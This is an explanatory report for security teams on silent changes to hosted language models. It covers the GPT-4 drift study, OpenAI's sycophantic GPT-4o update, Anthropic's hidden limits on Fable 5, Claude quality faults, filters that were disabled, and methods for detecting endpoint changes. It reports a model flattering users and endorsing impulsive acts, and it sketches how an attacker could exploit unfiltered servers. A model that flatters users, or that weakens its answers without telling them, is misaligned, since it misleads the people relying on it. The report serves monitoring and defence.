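A customer whose product has stopped working may not care which explanation is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They write that it is "little comfort" to learn that the capability still exists but needs a new prompt, and that programs built on the model might break. In one of the study's smaller tests, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "yes or no" in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had begun to write "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]." A program looking for the lowercase word would have failed almost every time, even though a person would not notice the change.

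Changes in output format can also make an update look better than it is. GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, but in the example Chen and colleagues examined, the March version had found the right answer. The surrounding software reported an error because the answer wasn't in the format it expected.

The distinction between ability and habit matters even less for security. A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime usually could explain it, and so could a model that has been jailbroken. Refusing is a habit that the vendor trains into a model by fine-tuning, and vendors change the fine-tuning more often than any other part of the model.

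Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the study doesn't show a decline in GPT-4's abilities. The study also offers no evidence that OpenAI degraded the model to save money, a popular theory at the time. Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 had gotten worse, and thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue. Customers could keep the March behavior by requesting that snapshot by name, but OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months.

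### Comparing answers as well as scores

On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by less than half a point between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 points and 12.2% of its answers changed, so between 4.5% and about 8% of its answers went from right to wrong, and up to 4% went from wrong to right. A team that recorded only accuracy would have missed most of these changes.

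Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey to measure how much the answers varied through randomness alone. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, answers differed on about 27% of questions, far more than randomness would explain. A security team can do the same with its own test set if it saves the individual answers and runs the set twice on the day it takes its baseline.

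### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years after the 2023 study measured its models from outside, OpenAI published its own account of an update that had gone wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

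OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

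An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest but critical answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users would rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favors the honest answer. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the scores are

honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64
flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

and training now favors the flattering answer, although the primary signal still prefers the honest one.

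Before the launch, OpenAI ran several kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally looked good |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Those users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off; some worried about its tone and style |
| A test for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process |

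OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a launch focused mostly on harm that malicious users might do, while a sycophantic model put ordinary users at risk.

OpenAI chose to trust good numbers over the vague unease of some of its testers, which it later called "the wrong call." In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler agrees that the right tests were missing and asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one.

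The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight. Testers probably have some doubts about most new versions, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. But when a tester says the model feels off, the company has good reason to find out what the tester noticed and write a test for it. In this case, that would have taken far less time than the rollback and the apology.

### What customers knew, and which models changed

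OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the update on social media as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality." The official release note, which BGR quotes, listed better memory, better problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes to the way it responds." Neither gave readers reason to expect that the model would start to endorse bad decisions. OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information.

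The changes then came quickly:

| Date (2025) | What ChatGPT users got |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | The new version of GPT-4o, in stages |
| Late on April 27 | The new version with a revised system prompt, to reduce the flattery |
| April 28–29 | The previous version again, over about 24 hours |

OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o for free users before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). For part of April 29, two people could therefore choose "GPT-4o" from the same menu and talk to different models. If a company had tested ChatGPT on Friday, its result would have been outdated by Monday, and a retest that Monday would have been outdated by Wednesday, although the displayed name stayed the same.

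Companies that had built products on GPT-4o needed to know whether their products had also received the update. Both of OpenAI's accounts, including the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of April 29, describe a change to "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" and do not name any model in the API, which other companies' programs use to access OpenAI's models. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported at release that developers could not yet use the new version through the API.

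Willison (2025) describes the API name chatgpt-4o-latest as an alias for whichever model ChatGPT was using, separate from the regular gpt-4o. The alias had received ChatGPT's March 2025 update, but OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts whether it also received the April one. If it did, the Sunday repair might not have helped companies using the alias, because OpenAI made that repair in ChatGPT's system prompt and API customers usually write their own.

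*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the faulty version as gpt-4o-2025-04-25 and the restored one as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Neither name appears in OpenAI's accounts. The second is particularly doubtful because OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's model in March 2025, so the restored version was probably newer than November 2024. A developer who trusted the article might have concluded, without good evidence, that a product running on the November snapshot was safe or that OpenAI had moved it to a different version.

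As with EchoLeak, the vendor's notice named a product but no version that customers could compare with their own records. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. Its later notes are clearer about where a change applies. In a February 2026 note, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5.2 Instant "in ChatGPT and the API" and said users should expect a more measured tone, but it gave no figures that a customer could check.

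### Why good averages missed it

OpenAI's averages could hide harm to a small group, much as the insurer's overall leak rate hid the risk to bereaved customers. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each user had one conversation a week, an update that raised the share of conversations with a harmful answer from 0.01% to 0.2% would increase their number from 50,000 to 1 million a week, and the average rating could still improve.

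Measuring the group separately might not have worked for OpenAI, because the people who received the harmful answers may have liked them. OpenAI used user ratings both in training and in the A/B test that was supposed to catch training mistakes. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will do better in both, and a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

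OpenAI needed a measure that could show the model getting worse even when users were pleased with it. One option is to test the model on a fixed set of bad plans, false beliefs and weak essays, and count how many it praises. Security teams need a similar measure for assistants that run on a vendor's model, because an assistant that follows instructions more readily may get better ratings from employees while also following more of the malicious instructions hidden in their email.

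OpenAI did not publish results for jailbreaks or prompt injection on either version of GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the update changed the model's resistance to these attacks.

### Lowering quality without telling the user

OpenAI was trying to improve GPT-4o when it made the model more sycophantic. In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately made a model worse at one kind of work and planned not to tell the people affected.

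Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with filters for several subjects. The filters for hacking and dangerous biology passed the request to an older model, as in Fable 5.1, and showed the user a notice. The filter for frontier AI development, such as the design of AI chips or of systems for training large models, instead let Fable 5 answer, but less effectively. In the original system card passage, preserved by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user." It listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the prompt before the model read it, using "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal calculations as it ran, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

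Anthropic explains in the revised system card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to do so anyway.

The reaction was hostile, even among researchers who usually support Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage." Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, described his access as "rug pulled in an under the table fashion." In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects), Lambert accepted the visible filters as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, but regarded the hidden one as the damaging part.

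Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them to find their limits. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and interfere with fewer legitimate requests, and that using one let it release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

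The argument for hiding the filter has some merit. An attacker who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears, and Anthropic warned that making the filter visible would mean more false alarms. Its visible filters were already oversensitive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set one off.

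A hidden filter leaves an honest customer worse off than a refusal does. If a model refuses to review some training software, the engineer will ask a colleague or use another model, but an engineer who gets a deliberately weakened review may conclude that the software has no serious bugs.

A customer would also have been unlikely to detect the filter by testing. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a team would need about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer, and that answer would look like an ordinary poor one.

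The 0.03% is another average, so it is a poor measure of how often the affected users received weakened answers. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If all of it did, and every organization sent the same number of requests, about 30% of those organizations' requests would have received weakened answers. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI systems tend to be heavy users, but it could still have been hundreds of times the published average.

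The update was only partly silent. Anthropic disclosed the policy in advance, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but would not have disclosed which answers it had weakened. It has since replaced that paragraph, and a changelog dated June 11 notes the change but omits the original wording. A security team that relies on a vendor's system card should therefore save a copy on the day of its assessment.

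Under the revised policy, chat apps that run Fable 5 show the user which model answered. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can choose to have an older model answer instead, and the response then records the switch. A company can count these blocks and switches in its own logs. If the count jumps while its employees' work stays the same, Anthropic has probably changed the filter.

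## Claude in 2025 and 2026: faults the vendor was slow to find

When OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic, it knew that it had replaced the model. Anthropic, however, twice spent weeks investigating complaints about Claude before it found that its own engineers had caused the problems. Each time, the problems had three overlapping causes in the software around the model, and customers saw the same model names throughout.

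### August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through its own service and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It aims to give customers the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on September 17, 2025, describes three faults that prevented this.

The first fault was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers to let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once. From August 5, some short requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers, for reasons Anthropic doesn't explain. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the million-token servers.

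| Where customers used Sonnet 4 | Share of requests misrouted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From August 5; worst hour on August 31 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at its peak | From August 12 |
| Google Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | August 27 to September 16 |

These figures cover different lengths of time, so the comparison is rough, but the initial misrouting rate on Anthropic's service was more than four times the peak on Bedrock, while Vertex AI misrouted fewer than one request in 250,000. A company that had tested Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI would have learned almost nothing about this fault on Anthropic's service.

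About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. As with repeated attacks, a low rate per request adds up over many requests. At a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

Misrouted requests were unevenly spread among users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky," so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have follow-ups sent there too. Some users were therefore affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

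The second fault corrupted the output. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimization meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change.

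The third fault was in how the software chose tokens. Before drawing a token at random, Anthropic's software keeps only the most probable ones, usually enough for their probabilities to add up to 99% or 99.9%. The model is too large for one chip, so the software has to collect and rank probabilities from many chips. It used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates but sometimes dropped the most likely token. If it dropped "Paris" after "The capital of France is," for example, the software would have to continue with something else.

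This fault had been hidden for months. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. It later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Probabilities of 40.12% and 40.08% round to the same number in the 16-bit format, but in 32 bits the first is higher. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens first.

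In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers deployed a fix for the mismatch (the company gives both the 25th and the 26th) and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k, which appeared only with certain models and batch sizes. Because of this fault, batching could remove the best token altogether, rather than only tipping near-ties between tokens as it did in the Feynman experiment.

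Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It undid the change in Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching problems. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also switched to an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

Customers learned about the faults in stages. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, described two faults on September 9, five weeks after the first had begun, and listed both as resolved. The notice covered Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 three days later. Users of Opus 4.1 did not learn that their model had also been faulty until the postmortem, so a team that had tested it on August 26 waited three weeks to find out that its results were suspect.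 The repair had also not reached everyone by September 9. Anthropic finished correcting the routing on Vertex AI around September 16 and was still rolling out the correction on Bedrock when it published the postmortem.

### March and April 2026

The second set of faults was in Claude Code itself, the program that assembles each request and sends it to the model. They also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, gives these dates:

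| Change | Introduced | Repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching fault that erased earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes before reporting back (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box and let them change the setting, so this was not a silent update.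 Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

The caching fault was an accident. Claude Code resends the conversation with every request, and Anthropic temporarily keeps a processed copy to avoid repeating the work. After an hour's break that copy is gone, so the next message requires processing the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites the extreme case of a user returning to a 900,000-token conversation, where the next message could use a large part of the user's allowance. Anthropic decided to delete Claude's old reasoning when a user came back from such a break.

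The program should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, but it deleted all but the latest block on every later turn of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The deletions also caused a mismatch between the conversation and its stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

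The last change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one of many tests can easily occur by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, but the same drop in two models makes chance less likely.

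The three changes did not affect the API, so a security team that tested Claude only through the API that spring would have missed them while its developers worked with an altered product. In 2025 the API itself had been faulty, so a team that uses both the API and the product needs to test both.

The last two repairs in the 2026 case were easier for customers to track because Claude Code runs on their machines and has version numbers. Anthropic names the versions that contain them, 2.1.101 and 2.1.116, so an ordinary software inventory could find the computers that still needed updating. A Reddit user cited by InfoQ claimed that the length instructions remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. This is a single report, but it is a reason to check a repair's effect as well as the version number.

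### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Small declines are hard to see in such tests. Suppose a coding test has 500 tasks and the model normally solves 70% of them. The difference between two runs has a standard error of

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 500] ≈ 2.9 percentage points

so a drop from 70% to 67% is about as large as the usual variation. With the formula the insurer used to detect a rise in leaks, an 80% chance of catching that drop takes about 3,000 tasks per version. Comparing the two versions task by task would reduce the number, though a model that varies from run to run limits the saving.

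The routing error was even harder to detect at first. If it affected 0.8% of requests and all of those failed, a test with one request per task would lose at most 0.8 points. Because routing was sticky, a whole test run could also go to healthy servers and show no loss. A test on a separate copy of the model would have missed the error, since the fault was in how requests reached the model.

Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes also hid the damage. If a stray character breaks a program, Claude can run the program, find the error and fix it. A test that checks only the final result then records a success, even though the user lost time. Recovery is less reassuring in security, because an assistant can't take back an email it has sent to an attacker.

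Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, which the engineers needed to reproduce the faults. Most security teams would want those limits, but they mean that the vendor may need customers to report a problem, with examples, before it can investigate.

In 2026, many Anthropic staff used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one. An internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning also made the caching fault hard to reproduce. The fault had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Long-idle sessions were common for some users, though Anthropic describes them as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the postmortem, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time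 prompting in such sessions than in new ones, and he counted 11 open as he wrote.

The three changes affected different users at different times, which caused confusion. Someone who used Claude Code for short tasks might have noticed the lower effort setting in March and never encountered the caching fault. Someone who had already chosen high effort might have seen no problem until late March, and then only after a break. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes affected an up-to-date copy, so a complaint from that week had another cause or came from someone who had not updated.

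Adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, may have been another cause. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he suspected it in a reply to a user on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny). He had read five of the user's transcripts, all with effort set to high, and found that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a list of software packages. The April postmortem does not include adaptive thinking among its three causes. Five transcripts don't establish a general fault, but they suggest that the published causes may not explain every complaint.

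Users sometimes had better evidence than the vendor's tests provided. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted toward editing before researching the problem. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms are consistent with it. Her method requires only saved logs and a count of what the agent did, so it works without a benchmark. A security team could count how often an agent reads a file before changing it, or contacts an address it has not used before.

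### What Anthropic promised in 2025

After the first set of faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems customers use, and faster tools for investigating users' reports without compromising privacy. Less than six months later, it again had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its tests again failed to reproduce the problem.

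This doesn't prove that Anthropic neglected its promises. The 2025 measures were mainly about the servers, and Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the servers and the API were working properly. But its repairs were not clearly faster in 2026. The 2025 faults lasted 30, 8 and about 10 days before Anthropic began to undo them, and the 2026 changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Continuous testing on "true production systems" should also have included Claude Code in the form customers received, so either it didn't or the tests were too narrow to detect the problems.

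To address that gap, Anthropic made new promises. More of its staff would use the exact public build, and it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would release changes that might reduce quality gradually, after a trial period. It also promised better automated code review. When Anthropic had both models review the code that had caused the caching fault, Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 did not.

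Automated review has since become more important. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code by October, and Anthropic said that nobody on the team had a complete mental picture of the program. A stronger automated reviewer may catch more faults than a person would, but fewer people will remember that an old workaround is still needed.

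Anthropic was also slow to explain the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reported on April 16 that Anthropic had answered a question about the complaints by pointing to a March 6 post about the effort setting. By the time that article appeared, Anthropic had already restored the old default and fixed the caching fault. It published its full account a week later.

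Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing quality. Anthropic denied this, and the postmortems give specific technical causes that explain the faults without it. In both, Anthropic also says that it does not deliberately make its models worse. Customers have reason to read that assurance narrowly. The March change lowered the model's effort setting in Claude Code without changing the model itself, and Anthropic knew from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse. Seven weeks after the April postmortem, Anthropic released Fable 5 with the hidden limits on AI development work.

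### When the same kind of fault removes a safeguard

Both postmortems are about quality. Anthropic doesn't report testing the faulty versions against prompt injection or jailbreaks, so the postmortems are not evidence that attacks became easier.

The security complaints from spring 2026 don't settle this either. Nolan quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security flaws and completed tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without the sample size or a separate figure for security flaws. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those rates are worryingly high, but too similar to suggest a sudden decline. They also measure flaws in the code Claude writes, not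 whether an attacker can take control of Claude.

Similar faults could affect a model's filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company's released models come with safeguards, including classifiers that filter what the model receives. A routing error could send a request to a server without the right classifier, and a wrong default could leave a classifier switched off.

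The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers ran with a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off the logging of suspicious requests, so there was no record to alert anyone.

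Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The fault affected contractors rather than ordinary customers, and the classifiers were unrelated to prompt injection. The incident shows that a wrong setting can disable a safeguard for eleven months without anyone noticing. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

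User complaints exposed the quality faults. But people rarely complain that a filter has failed to block them, and an attacker who notices has good reason not to report it. A security team therefore can't count on complaints to reveal a lost safeguard. It has to test the safeguard by sending requests that should be blocked, through the same product and platform that its employees use.

One test a day would soon reveal a filter that was off for everyone, but a partial fault would take many more tests to find. If a routing error left 0.8% of requests unfiltered, the team would need 373 independent tests for a 95% chance that at least one went unfiltered. With sticky routing, each test would need its own session, because requests in the same session would tend to reach the same server. Sticky routing would also help an attacker, because after one request had reached an unfiltered server, the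 next ones would probably go there too.

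## Watching 189 model endpoints for unannounced changes

User complaints exposed the faults in Claude, but relying on them is a slow way to learn that a hosted model has changed. An outsider can instead send an endpoint the same prompt at regular intervals and check whether the answers change. Until recently, this cost too much to do widely. The DailyBench project asked five models benchmark questions four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

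In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a method that costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year. They used it to watch 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

### From one token to an alarm

Along with the text, some vendors return the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. A probability of 61%, for example, has a log probability of about −0.5. The method has five steps:

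1. Send the endpoint a very short prompt, the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output.
2. Record the log probabilities that come back, usually for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
3. Repeat the request and average each token's log probability over the period.
4. Do the same in a later period, and calculate how far the averages have moved.
5. Use a statistical test to find how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

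The averaging is necessary because identical requests rarely return identical values. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log probabilities for "x" varied around a steady average, for the same reasons that repeated answers differ at a temperature of zero.

Suppose an endpoint usually answers "x" with "Hello" or "It," and the monitor sends four requests on Monday and four on Tuesday:

| Request | "Hello," Monday | "Hello," Tuesday | "It," Monday | "It," Tuesday |
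|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −1.60 | −1.46 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.60 | −1.57 | −1.49 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.56 | −1.62 | −1.47 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −1.61 | −1.50 |
| Average | −0.50 | −0.58 | −1.60 | −1.48 |

The average moved by 0.08 for "Hello" and by 0.12 for "It," so the gap between the two days is

(0.08 + 0.12) ÷ 2 = 0.10

If nothing changed overnight, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and other ways of dividing the eight responses into two groups of four should often give a gap as large. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the same one with the days swapped give a gap of 0.10. The chance of such a result with no change is therefore 2 in 70, or 2.9%, and a monitor with a 5% threshold would report a change. With larger samples, the software runs this permutation test on a random selection of divisions instead of all of them.

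In this example, the chance of "Hello" fell from 61% to 56%. A monitor that records only the words would need about 1,400 answers from each day to detect that fall reliably, according to the formula the insurer used to detect a rise in leaks. Log probabilities show the fall in eight requests because each response gives the probability directly.

### How small a change the method can find

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. They fine-tuned some copies on 1 to 512 examples, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared their method with two other methods. One tracks changes in accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares whole answers.

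They scored each method by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison in which the model changed than to a randomly chosen one in which it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices |
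|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so log probability tracking's accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the algebra questions cost more than 2,000 times as much. Log probability tracking also detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one in 1,000 weights, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing.

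All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added values. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. This is a weakness for security monitoring because someone can use LoRA to change a particular behavior, such as a model's refusal of harmful requests.

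An AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise. With 8,760 hourly comparisons a year, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 88, so real endpoints need a much stricter rule for raising an alarm.

### What the field study found

For the field study, Chauvin and colleagues queried the 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 readings with the previous 24, and counted a change only if the gap exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

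A gap of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The gap of 0.10 in the example would not have counted. A change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks might not have counted either, because no two neighboring days would differ much. The rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it probably also makes the total too low.

The 37 suspected changes occurred on 29 endpoints. Two of them appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint, so there were probably 35 separate events.

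| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Total years of observation | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
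| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

A company using five endpoints that changed at the average rate would see about four changes a year. The averages for single providers are rough because most are based on a handful of events. Among the providers with no detected changes, OpenAI's result is the most informative. The rule of three puts its rate below about 0.43 changes per endpoint a year, if its endpoints change independently. Those endpoints included dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and the result suggests that OpenAI mostly left its API models unchanged in a year when it changed ChatGPT several times.

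Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Although the published file does not change, the provider still chooses the hardware, numerical precision and serving software. Part of the imbalance comes from the sample, in which OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for only about a quarter of the observation time. Assuming those three served only closed models, open models still changed about four times as often, at 1.1 times a year compared with 0.3.

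Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the count is based only on statistics. The records contain some clues about causes. On one Crusoe endpoint, the model's most likely answer to "x" changed to a different token. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

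### Endpoints that return only text

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for the rest that needs only the text they return. It uses "border inputs," which are prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability.

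The softmax formula explains why ties are useful. If the top token's score leads the second by a small amount d, and no other token comes close, its probability is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d ÷ T))

Suppose an update moves the logits of two tied top tokens apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the higher token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so an endpoint that used to alternate between two words now almost always gives the same one. The same update has no visible effect on an ordinary prompt with one clear top token. The paper proves that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes grows without limit for tied prompts and falls to zero for the others.

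Rounding causes many exact ties between scores, which should otherwise be extremely rare, and small variations between requests then decide the answer. To find prompts that produce ties, B3IT sends an endpoint many short inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It collects 50 reference answers to each of five of these border inputs, and later checks each input with three new answers.

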